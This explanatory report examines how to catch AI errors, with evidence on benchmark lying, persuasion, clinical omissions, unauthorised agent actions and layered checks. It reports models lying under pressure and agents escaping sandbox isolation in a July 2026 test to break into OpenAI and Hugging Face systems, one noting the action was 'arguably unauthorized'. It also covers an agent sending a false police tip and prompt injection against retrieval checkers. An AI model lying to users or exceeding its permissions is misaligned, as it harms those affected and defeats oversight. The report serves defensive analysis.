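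3. Another language model reads each reply and records what it asserts about the proposition, if anything.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

A reply under pressure does not count as a lie if the model's neutral answers conflict, which is classed as having no belief, or if the reply avoids the question, which is classed as evasion.

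| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |

A test that compared only the statement under pressure with the truth would mark the answers in the last two rows equally wrong. But more knowledge would help only the model in the last row, because the model in the middle row already answers correctly without pressure.

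Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5%, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5% and Grok 2 on 63%. None of the models they show a full breakdown for was explicitly honest on more than 46%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief on at least 27%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

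Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This doesn't prove that size causes lying, because larger models may be better at following instructions, and many of the pressure prompts are in effect instructions to write something false.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics and to write disinformation. In such cases the user may well know that the text is false, and it misleads somebody else. A model that writes a false press release on request poses a different risk from one that deceives its own user, but the overall lie rate includes both.

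The measurement is also imperfect. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

A model may also contradict its own earlier judgment under milder pressure. In an experiment that one of its researchers describes in Stuff (2026), a model generates true and false statements about a film or book, then tries to verify them in a separate conversation. When the researchers then challenge it with its own false claims, it sometimes accepts ones it had identified as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes replies that combined an invented reference to Hitler in a film with accurate historical details, which made the invention more believable.

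### Could lies vary more than honest answers?

A filter could catch some lies if they changed from sample to sample. They might, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model under pressure to understate the poverty rate might answer 4%, 6% and 8% in different samples, whereas honest samples would all give 11.4%. A yes-or-no question allows only one lie, so false answers would agree more often.

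The MASK results don't show whether a model lies consistently when given the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-4o's lie rate of 44.5% could mean that it lies every time on 44.5% of the prompts, so the entropy of the lies is zero. It could also mean that it lies in 44.5% of samples on every prompt. If the other samples were honest, the answers to a yes-or-no question would then have an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would withhold nearly all of them. To test this directly, researchers could draw ten replies to each pressure prompt and compare the entropy of replies to prompts that usually produce lies with that of replies to prompts that usually produce honest answers.

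The closest evidence comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). Earlier research had found higher entropy in the token probabilities of models that were lying. Kumar measured entropy inside four Gemma 3 models told to answer honestly or deceptively, and found that the difference between honest and deceptive answers varied in size and even in direction. This suggests that entropy is not a dependable sign of lying. But entropy inside a model differs from disagreement between finished answers, and a model that lies on instruction may behave differently from one that learned to lie because training rewarded it. In one dataset, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, which could have hidden a real difference in entropy.

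*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy between samples, but for misconceptions rather than lies. On TruthfulQA, entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58, too low to be of much use. The researchers drew five samples at a temperature of 0.7, and a higher temperature might have revealed more variation.

Wrong answers seem to change more readily than right ones when a user objects. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), up to 50% of initially wrong answers changed by the fourth turn of a conversation, compared with about 10% of right ones. A system could object to every answer itself and release only those that don't change. At these rates, if a model was right on 70% of questions, the system would release 78% of its answers, and 81% of those would be right.

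This method would work badly for a model that gives in to objections too easily. If it abandoned every answer, the system would have nothing to release. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) also found that models were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones, but DeepSeek-V3 still abandoned between 27% and 70% of its right answers, depending on the kind of objection.

### Honesty training and belief comparison

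Ren and colleagues tried two ways to reduce lying. The simpler one added an instruction to be honest and truthful. It raised the honesty score, which is 100% minus the lie rate, by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. For the other, they recorded the models' activations after prompts for honest answers and after prompts for dishonest ones, then trained a small addition to the network to shift activations in the honest direction. This raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Both models, which date from 2023, still lied on some examples.

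Training a model to resist false claims can also make it reject valid corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Mistral 7B adopted misinformation 44% of the time on average. Training it only to resist persuasion reduced this to 17%, while training it only to accept persuasion raised it to 69%. Training it to do both resulted in a rate of 42%, only slightly below the original 44%.

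Even partly successful honesty training can make a filter more effective. In the example of the user who suggests A, raters approved agreement 20 percentage points more often than correction. If clearer guidelines reduced that gap to 5 points, the probability of the false answer would fall from 0.96 to 0.54. The model would still be wrong more than half the time, but its samples would usually disagree, so the filter would withhold most of these answers.

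A product can also compare a model's beliefs during use by asking the same question again, without the user's opinion or any role or goal that might favour a false answer, and checking whether the two answers match. This would catch an answer that the model gives only because the user suggested it, but would miss a falsehood that the model repeats when asked neutrally. That can happen if the model has learned a misconception or if training has rewarded the falsehood in every context.

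The comparison will also raise false alarms, because an answer may change for a good reason, such as new evidence from the user. Ren and colleagues avoided such prompts, but a product can't avoid them. Lies are probably also much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark that tries to provoke them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are lies, and the comparison correctly judges 86.4% of the lies and 86.4% of the honest statements. It would flag about 17 lies and 133 honest statements, so only about one flag in nine would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers an automatic search for evidence, but not if a person has to review each one.

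## Accurate answers that cause harm, omissions and unauthorised actions

If ten samples all give the same correct answer, their semantic entropy is zero and a filter will release the answer. That is the right decision for most questions, but the score doesn't account for who is asking, what they will do with the answer or how many people it could hurt.

The expected harm from an answer is

P(wrong) × harm if wrong + P(right) × harm if right

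A good filter lowers the probability that a released answer is wrong, and weighting errors by severity changes only the harm counted from wrong answers. Right answers usually do almost no harm. But when someone wants help to hurt others, a right answer can do more harm than a wrong one. The filter then makes the average released answer more dangerous, because a larger share of released answers are right.

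### Dependable help for a harmful purpose

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps. The person behind it needs a correct answer at each step and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The table uses the rates from the earlier example of 1,000 answers, where the filter withholds 23.5% of them.

| | Correct answer at one step | Correct answers at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70% | 2.8% |
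| Filter, and the person gives up when it withholds an answer | 63% | 1.0% |
| Filter, and the person finds 80% of the withheld answers elsewhere | 82% | 13% |

The filter hinders someone who relies on the model alone, but it helps anyone who can find the right answer elsewhere for more than about 30% of the withheld questions, because they know which questions to look up. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores the chance to notice a failure and retry, so only the direction of the effect is meaningful.

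Researchers call the help that a model gives *uplift*, and measure it by comparing people with and without access to the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that model a biological workflow with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

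Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or reducing it by about three quarters. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 40% to succeed with models and 19% without, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

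Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit seems most likely, though the trial can't rule out that models gave no benefit.

The trial did not test filtering, but the models often gave incorrect technical details for one of the tasks. A filter could have warned participants about these details only if the details changed from run to run. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the other group, but the materials they asked for were correct about as often. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

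To prevent this kind of harm, a system must check the request as well as the answer. A *use policy* sets out what help the developer will not provide. A *classifier*, usually a separate program, estimates whether a request or draft answer breaks the policy. It can block an accurate and consistent answer because its estimate doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, so their results describe uplift without this control.

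Classifiers make mistakes too, especially when a researcher and an attacker would ask a question in the same words. A developer who adds an uncertainty filter should repeat any earlier misuse tests with the filter on, because those tests measured a less dependable system.

### Persuasion that doesn't need falsehoods

An argument can do harm even if every claim in it is true, for example when a fraudster quotes real statistics to win someone's trust. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current models are.

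In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a model, and rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models shifted them by a further 4.6 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

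The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which partners had given them false information.

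A filter that removed false claims would therefore leave most of the persuasive power. If it cut a quarter of the 37 claims, about 28 would remain, more than twice as many as the slowed-down models made. This estimate is rough because the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and the limits on the models changed more than the number of claims.

Persuasion is not harmful in itself, as the donations show, and its effects fade. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But that is often too late for someone who has already voted or sent money to a fraudster.

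Use policies can restrict who runs persuasion campaigns with a model and for what purpose. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time cannot easily enforce them, because each conversation may contain only polite and accurate arguments. The developer would also have to check each account's activity across many conversations. Telling the audience that a machine wrote the message may not be enough either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not reduce persuasion.

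### Warnings that are missing

Suppose a model summarises a hospital stay for a patient who has started taking a blood thinner. The summary gives the right drug, dose and follow-up date, and every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the warning in the patient's record not to take ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with the drug.

Claim-by-claim scoring can't find this omission, just as it can't find the heart murmur missing from a discharge summary. Looking up each claim in the patient's record doesn't help, because the software checks only what the model wrote.

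Comparing several complete drafts can reveal an omission only if at least one draft includes the missing information. If the model includes a warning in 40% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of nine further drafts contains it is 1 − 0.6⁹, or 99%. The software would still have to identify which of the many differences between drafts matter.

A filter can also create omissions. In the example of 1,000 answers, the filter withheld one in ten correct answers. If it deleted correct claims from a summary at the same rate, a summary with 20 of them would lose two, possibly including a drug allergy. Marking uncertain claims is safer than deleting them because the reader can still see and check them.

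In medical advice, most serious errors appear to be omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark that counts harm from both missing and bad advice, and compares it with the harm of doing nothing. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark's tests of 20 language models and four clinical tools found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A filter that removed every harmful statement would therefore leave more than 80% of those errors.

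Omissions are also common in clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. These rates don't measure how much harm each kind of error does. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

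In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on summaries they received in their normal work. Most comments were positive. When the doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The true number of omissions was probably higher, because doctors can't easily notice what a summary leaves out.

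However, many omissions are harmless. Williams and colleagues found in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

A model that seldom gives harmful advice may still cause harm by leaving information out. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions, with higher scores for worse harm. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for statements but 1.13 for omissions. All six models had average omission scores between 0.79 and 2.28, while none scored above 0.61 for statements. Claude Opus, one of the models tested, assigned these scores, so doctors should check them before anyone relies on the ranking.

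Asking another model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as judges of clinical notes. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges did not make them usable for detecting omissions, though more reasoning helped somewhat. The researchers, who sell evaluation tools, conclude that a judge needs something outside the note to compare it with.

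A completeness checklist can identify omissions. For *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, clinicians listed the information that a summary should contain when a newborn leaves intensive care. An evaluator then compared each item in the summary with the patient's full record. Listed information that was in the record but missing from the summary counted as an omission. Unsupported statements and contradictions had their own categories.

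The checklist replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the summary list the current medicines?" It works best for documents with standard content. A chatbot that answers any medical question would need a different list for each kind of question, and even a good list will miss a rare warning that nobody thought to include.

### Actions that nobody authorised

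Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, meaning for it to remove only temporary files. In ten test runs, the agent deletes the old backups every time. This frees up space, and the semantic entropy is zero because the agent always chooses the same action. But the agent may delete the backups only if their owner has allowed it, and semantic entropy can't show whether they have because it is computed from the agent's own choices.

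In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

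An uncertainty score for the technical steps would have measured the wrong thing, because more reliable steps would have made the intrusion more effective. OpenAI quotes one agent's written reasoning, which described the action as "arguably unauthorized" before the attack continued, so a lack of information about their limits does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Other agents declined to take part, so comparing several agents' decisions might have revealed disagreement in this case. That comparison would fail if training had made all of them willing to go ahead.

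The agents also seldom gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent rewarded only for solutions has no reason to stop, just as a model has no reason to answer "I don't know" on a benchmark that gives no credit for it. OpenAI plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible, and is training them to stay within their task and permissions.

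Limits on what an agent can do should not depend on training alone. Software outside the model can restrict which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, and require a person's approval before an action that is hard to undo. The agent in the server example could have permission to delete files only in the temporary folder. It would then be unable to delete the backups, even if it was confident that deleting them was a good idea.

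Such limits can also prevent mistakes that don't involve hacking. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. An agent that could read pages but not submit forms could not have sent the tip.

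In the Hugging Face incident, though, restrictions were in place and the agents found ways around them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Somebody also has to watch what the agents do. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no such monitoring was running on these tests. The estimate may be too optimistic for other kinds of incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this one.

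## How to combine uncertainty scores with other checks

A filter based on semantic entropy releases any wrong answer that the model always repeats, and it can't detect a missing warning or a dangerous request. Developers can combine it with other checks that catch some of these failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, calls this approach *defence-in-depth* and compares it with infection control. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they can greatly reduce the risk of infection.

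The comparison holds only if the layers are independent, so that one still works when another fails. The experts also warn that no current technique can ensure the reliability that critical domains need, and that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

### One question through the layers

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot: "My son weighs 35 pounds and has chickenpox. How much ibuprofen can I give him for the fever?" The model learned about ibuprofen mostly from text on adults, and it answers "400 mg" every time, which is too high for a small child. The answer also leaves out that health services generally advise against ibuprofen for children with chickenpox unless a doctor recommends it, because of a risk of serious skin infections.

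Before the model answers, a classifier marks the question as high-stakes because it concerns a child's dose. The model drafts its answer, and the software draws ten samples. All of them give 400 mg, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the system relied on this score alone, it would now show the parent the answer.

Because the stakes are high, the draft goes through every other check. The software searches a medicines database and finds a children's limit of, say, 10 mg per kilogram. A calculator converts 35 pounds to 16 kilograms and gives a maximum of 160 mg, which contradicts the draft. The software looks up only what the draft claims, so this comparison doesn't reveal the missing chickenpox warning. But a different model, which answers the question without seeing the draft, mentions chickenpox.

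The harm policy allows the question, because parents have good reason to ask it, but requires a pharmacist to settle any disagreement about a child's medicine. The pharmacist tells the parent not to give ibuprofen without speaking to a doctor. The log records the draft, the result of each check and the correction, so the developer can look for the same mistake in other answers.

| Step | Receives | Returns | Misses |
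|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes classifier | The question | High or low stakes | Danger in an ordinary-looking question |
| Draft | The question | One answer | Whatever the model doesn't know |
| Uncertainty score | Ten samples | A number | Errors that all the samples share |
| Retrieval | The question and the draft's claims | Passages with their dates | Sources that the search doesn't find |
| Claim check | Each claim and the passages | Supported, contradicted or not found | Omissions, and errors in the source |
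| Different model | The question without the draft | A second answer | Errors that both models make |
| Harm policy | The question, the draft and the user's permissions | Allow, change or block | Harmful requests split into innocent parts |
| Person | The draft and all the results | Approve, correct or refuse | Errors overlooked through haste or trust |
| Log | All of the above and later corrections | Error rates | Errors that nobody discovers |

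A mistake at the first step can cause the system to skip later ones. For example, if someone asks whether to clean a bath with bleach and then vinegar, the classifier may label the question as housework, even though mixing the two releases a poisonous gas. The answer might then get no check beyond the uncertainty score.

The next table shows which checks can catch which errors. The entries are rough judgements, not measured rates.

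| Error | Uncertainty score | Source check | Calculator or test | Different model | Harm policy and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Usually | Usually | If someone can calculate the answer | Usually | No |
| Learned misconception or outdated fact | No | If the source is right and current | No | Sometimes | No |
| Error caused by the wording | If the samples use different wordings | Usually | Sometimes | Often | No |
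| Wrong calculation | If the result varies | Rarely | Yes, if the inputs are right | Sometimes | No |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | If it doesn't see the user's opinion | No |
| False report of finished work | Sometimes | With a log of actions | Often, by running the program | Sometimes | No |
| Missing warning | No | With a checklist | No | Sometimes | No |
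| Accurate answer for a harmful purpose | No | No | No | No | Often |
| Unauthorised action | No | No | No | Sometimes | If software enforces the limits |

A person can in principle catch any of these errors, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people tend to trust AI systems too much and that many decisions happen too fast for a person to review. Artsi and colleagues report that in Goh and colleagues' randomised trial with 50 doctors, those who saw a model's suggested diagnoses tended to settle on narrower lists of possibilities. It may therefore help to have the pharmacist read the parent's question and decide on an answer before seeing the draft.

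### Blocking answers and choosing what to check

A system can use an uncertainty score to block an answer or to decide which answers get an expensive check. Blocking requires no work beyond computing the score, but it also withholds right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 70 of the 235 withheld were right. If an expert who never made mistakes reviewed those 235, the system could release the 70 right ones, and coverage would rise from 76.5% to 83.5%.

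Reviewing the 235 uncertain answers is an efficient use of the expert's time because it exposes 165 errors, while reviewing 235 answers at random would expose about 70. However, the expert would never see the other 765 answers, so the 135 errors among them, including 95 consistent errors, would still reach users.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes an algorithm with this weakness. It samples several answers from one model and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the answer if disagreement is below a lower threshold and reports a hallucination if disagreement is above an upper one. If disagreement falls between the two, it samples answers from a second model and compares them with those of the first. Using the second model only in these cases saves a lot of computation, but if the first model repeats the same error in every sample, as with the chatbot's 400 mg, the algorithm accepts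 the answer without checking it against the second model.

To catch such errors, a system also has to check some confident answers. It should check all the high-stakes ones, as it did for the parent, and a random share of the rest. Suppose a tenth of the 765 confident answers are high-stakes, and the system also checks 5% of the others. With the 235 uncertain answers, that makes about 346 checks, roughly a third of the 1,000 answers. Detectors that use a second model's activations or the sensitivity of gradients could help choose which confident answers to check, but they miss too many errors to replace a random sample.

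Auditing 5% of low-stakes confident answers prevents few errors directly, since the other 95% still go out unchecked. It helps mainly by catching errors that recur. If 200 people a month ask the same question and the model always gives the same wrong answer, even a 2% audit has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of catching the error that month. The developer can then correct the answer for everyone who asks later. If only two people ask the question, the chance is about 4%, so audits will miss most errors on rarely asked questions.

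### Checking claims against sources

*Retrieval* means searching documents or a database for relevant information. A system can retrieve documents before the model writes, to inform the answer, or afterwards, to check its claims. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's interest rate at 4.25% when the latest data show 5.00%. If the model always gave the old rate, sampling several answers would not reveal the error, but looking up the rate would. Pesaranghader and Li recommend retrieval rather than retraining for errors caused by outdated data.

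A search of a legal database will find a real case even if it decided something other than what the citation claims. To catch that error, the software has to find the relevant passage and test whether the passage entails the claim, much as semantic entropy tests pairs of answers. The software can also misread a correct passage. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" on a prescription means once daily in Britain but the right eye in North America.

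Bischof and colleagues used GPT-4 and three established drug-information systems to look for interactions in real patients' medication lists. The standard method using these systems found 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. For interactions that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the standard method found 85 and GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when asked specifically about this risk. GPT-4 is an old model, and the comparison may favour the established systems if their alerts determined which interactions counted as relevant.

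The size of the gap still suggests that it is better to search such a database using the patient's whole medication list than to look up only the interactions the draft mentions, because the wider search can find interactions the model left out. Similarly, for the parent's question, a search for "ibuprofen, child, chickenpox" could have returned the missing warning, but a search for the 400 mg dose probably would not have.

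Sources can be wrong or out of date. The *Cureus* paper on the invented disease bixonimania would have passed a citation check until its retraction. A developer can reduce this risk by preferring official pages, comparing dates, searching for retractions and counting several copies of one text as a single source. The low correction rates of external-knowledge methods in the rewording experiments suggest that even a correct source doesn't always lead to a correct answer.

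Retrieval also exposes a checker to attack. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and a model that reads the text may follow them. A checker that searches the open web could therefore find a page with hidden instructions to approve the claim. According to developers' figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of such attacks fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

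### Calculators and proofs

Some answers can be worked out, and then a calculator or other program is a better check than a second opinion. Take HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. Artsi and colleagues point out that American laboratories report it as a percentage and European ones in mmol/mol, and that a careless conversion by a model could reverse a decision about treatment. The conversion is roughly

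mmol/mol = 10.93 × (percentage − 2.15)

so 6.5%, a common threshold for diagnosing diabetes, corresponds to about 48 mmol/mol. A calculator gets this right every time.

The calculator will still give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. If the software reads the boy's 35 pounds as 35 kilograms, the calculator will return a maximum of 350 mg, more than twice the correct figure. Gemini similarly got the total for small-boat arrivals wrong because one of its numbers covered an extra day. Checks on units, dates and plausible ranges can catch some of these mistakes. For instance, the software could ask for the boy's age and flag the weight as unlikely, since few four-year-olds weigh 35 kilograms.

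A correct result can also hide faulty reasoning. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that rightly advises a bank to refuse a mortgage, but on the grounds that a ratio exceeds 0.7, when the limit in the guidelines is 0.6. Checking only the decision would miss this error, and the model might then approve an applicant whose ratio is 0.65.

For mathematics and software, a *proof assistant* such as Lean can check reasoning as well as results. Someone, often the model itself, writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the claim follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of the model's confidence. A developer could use this to show that a dosing program returns at most 10 mg per kilogram for any weight a user enters.

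The proof would not show that 10 mg per kilogram is the right limit, or that ibuprofen suits a child with chickenpox. It also doesn't cover the model's other answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers can't yet scale proofs about a model's behaviour to large models, and that such proofs assume real use matches the test conditions. Checking one formal proof is much easier, but most questions in medicine and law have no formal version.

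### How much two checks overlap

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors get past both. If the second check instead misses half of the errors that got past the first, the share is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Of 300 errors, 30 would then reach users instead of 12. The checks' separate miss rates don't determine which figure applies.

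Two checks can miss many of the same errors just because some kinds of error are harder to catch than others. In the example of 1,000 answers, the filter missed 40 of 200 confabulations and 95 of 100 consistent errors. The table shows the effect of adding a second check, which is either another agreement-based score with the same miss rates or a source check that misses 20% of each kind of error. Within each kind, the second check's misses are independent of the filter's.

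| Second check | Confabulations left | Consistent errors left | Share of the 300 errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 45% |
| Another agreement score | 8 | 90 | 33% |
| Source check | 8 | 19 | 9% |

The two agreement scores together miss 33% of errors, because nearly all the consistent errors get past both. Multiplying their overall miss rates (45% × 45%) gives about 20%, which is too low. The source check is much more useful here because it finds consistent errors at least as well as it finds confabulations.

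More checks also produce more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 10% of right answers, together they flag 19%, or 133 of the 700 right answers instead of 70. A system that blocks every flagged answer loses coverage with each check it adds. This is another reason to send flagged answers to a better check, such as human review, before withholding them.

### When different models make the same mistake

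Asking a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and how often they would have matched if they had chosen wrong options at random.

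| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture in the Hugging Face collection. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a weak second model with a strong one may reduce errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match the first model's.

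Random choice is a low standard for judging how often models share wrong answers, because one wrong option is often much more tempting than the others, and even people answering independently might choose it. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the agreement, since two accurate models would both choose the correct option and be marked wrong. For a developer who wants a second opinion, though, a shared mistake does the same harm whether it comes from similar training or a tempting option.

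These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who found that a large Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's consistent errors. But Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of the Qwen model's consistent errors, even when the Llama model answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which allow far more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, and required the Llama model to repeat the error consistently.

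An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose model A makes 100 consistent errors, and model B gets 30 of the same questions wrong. On 18 of those 30, B gives the same wrong answer as A, and on 10 of the 18 it does so every time. The models then agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, as in the Helm collection, while 10% of A's consistent errors are also consistent errors for B. If B answers each question once, comparing its answers with A's will miss at least 18 of A's 100 errors, and the two answers will differ on the other 82.

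Agreement can also mislead when models act as judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of ten judges and found an average of 0.21. Whether a set of N models gives more evidence than one depends on this correlation, ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers as

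p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where p is each model's probability of being right. The N models are therefore worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or 4.8 in this case. They found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

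### Whether voting guarantees reliability

A majority vote among models becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided the models are better than chance and make independent errors. If their errors are correlated, the vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the group also included weaker models and a developer doesn't always know in advance which model is best.

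On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. No voting rule can identify which model that is, but a system could release an answer only when all 15 agree. It would then answer at most 1.6% of all questions wrongly, because all 15 models were wrong on only that share. This would require generating 15 answers per question and would probably leave many questions unanswered. Disagreement between models may therefore be more useful for deciding when to check an answer than for choosing one.

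Voting can work well when the models' errors are only weakly correlated, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) identifies as the decisive condition. The paper found that agreement among independently trained models can select right answers better than *process reward models*, which are trained to grade each step of a solution. Math problems with numerical answers may make errors less correlated, because there are many ways to be wrong and mistaken models are less likely to give the same number.

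In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the software company Lyzr make a much stronger claim. They claim that their system, using models with a 5% error rate, makes only 3.4 errors per million steps, the most that the "six sigma" manufacturing standard allows. The system splits a task into small steps and has five inexpensive models carry out each one. It groups the answers by meaning and accepts the largest group if it holds at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it adds four more answers at a time, up to 13 in total.

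The calculation starts from independent errors. The probability that at least three of five models are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

or 0.116%. For 13 models, the same formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4, which is the limit the system had to meet. An appendix explains that the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so the headline figure doesn't come from counting errors. Counting them would take a very large test: to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, somebody would have to check about 880,000 steps without finding a single error.

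The errors are not independent even by the paper's own account. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and they give a formula for this case:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × rate with independent errors + ρ × error rate of one model

With ρ = 0.08, the error rate is almost exactly 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among judges, though on a different task. The error rate at that correlation would be about 10,500 per million.

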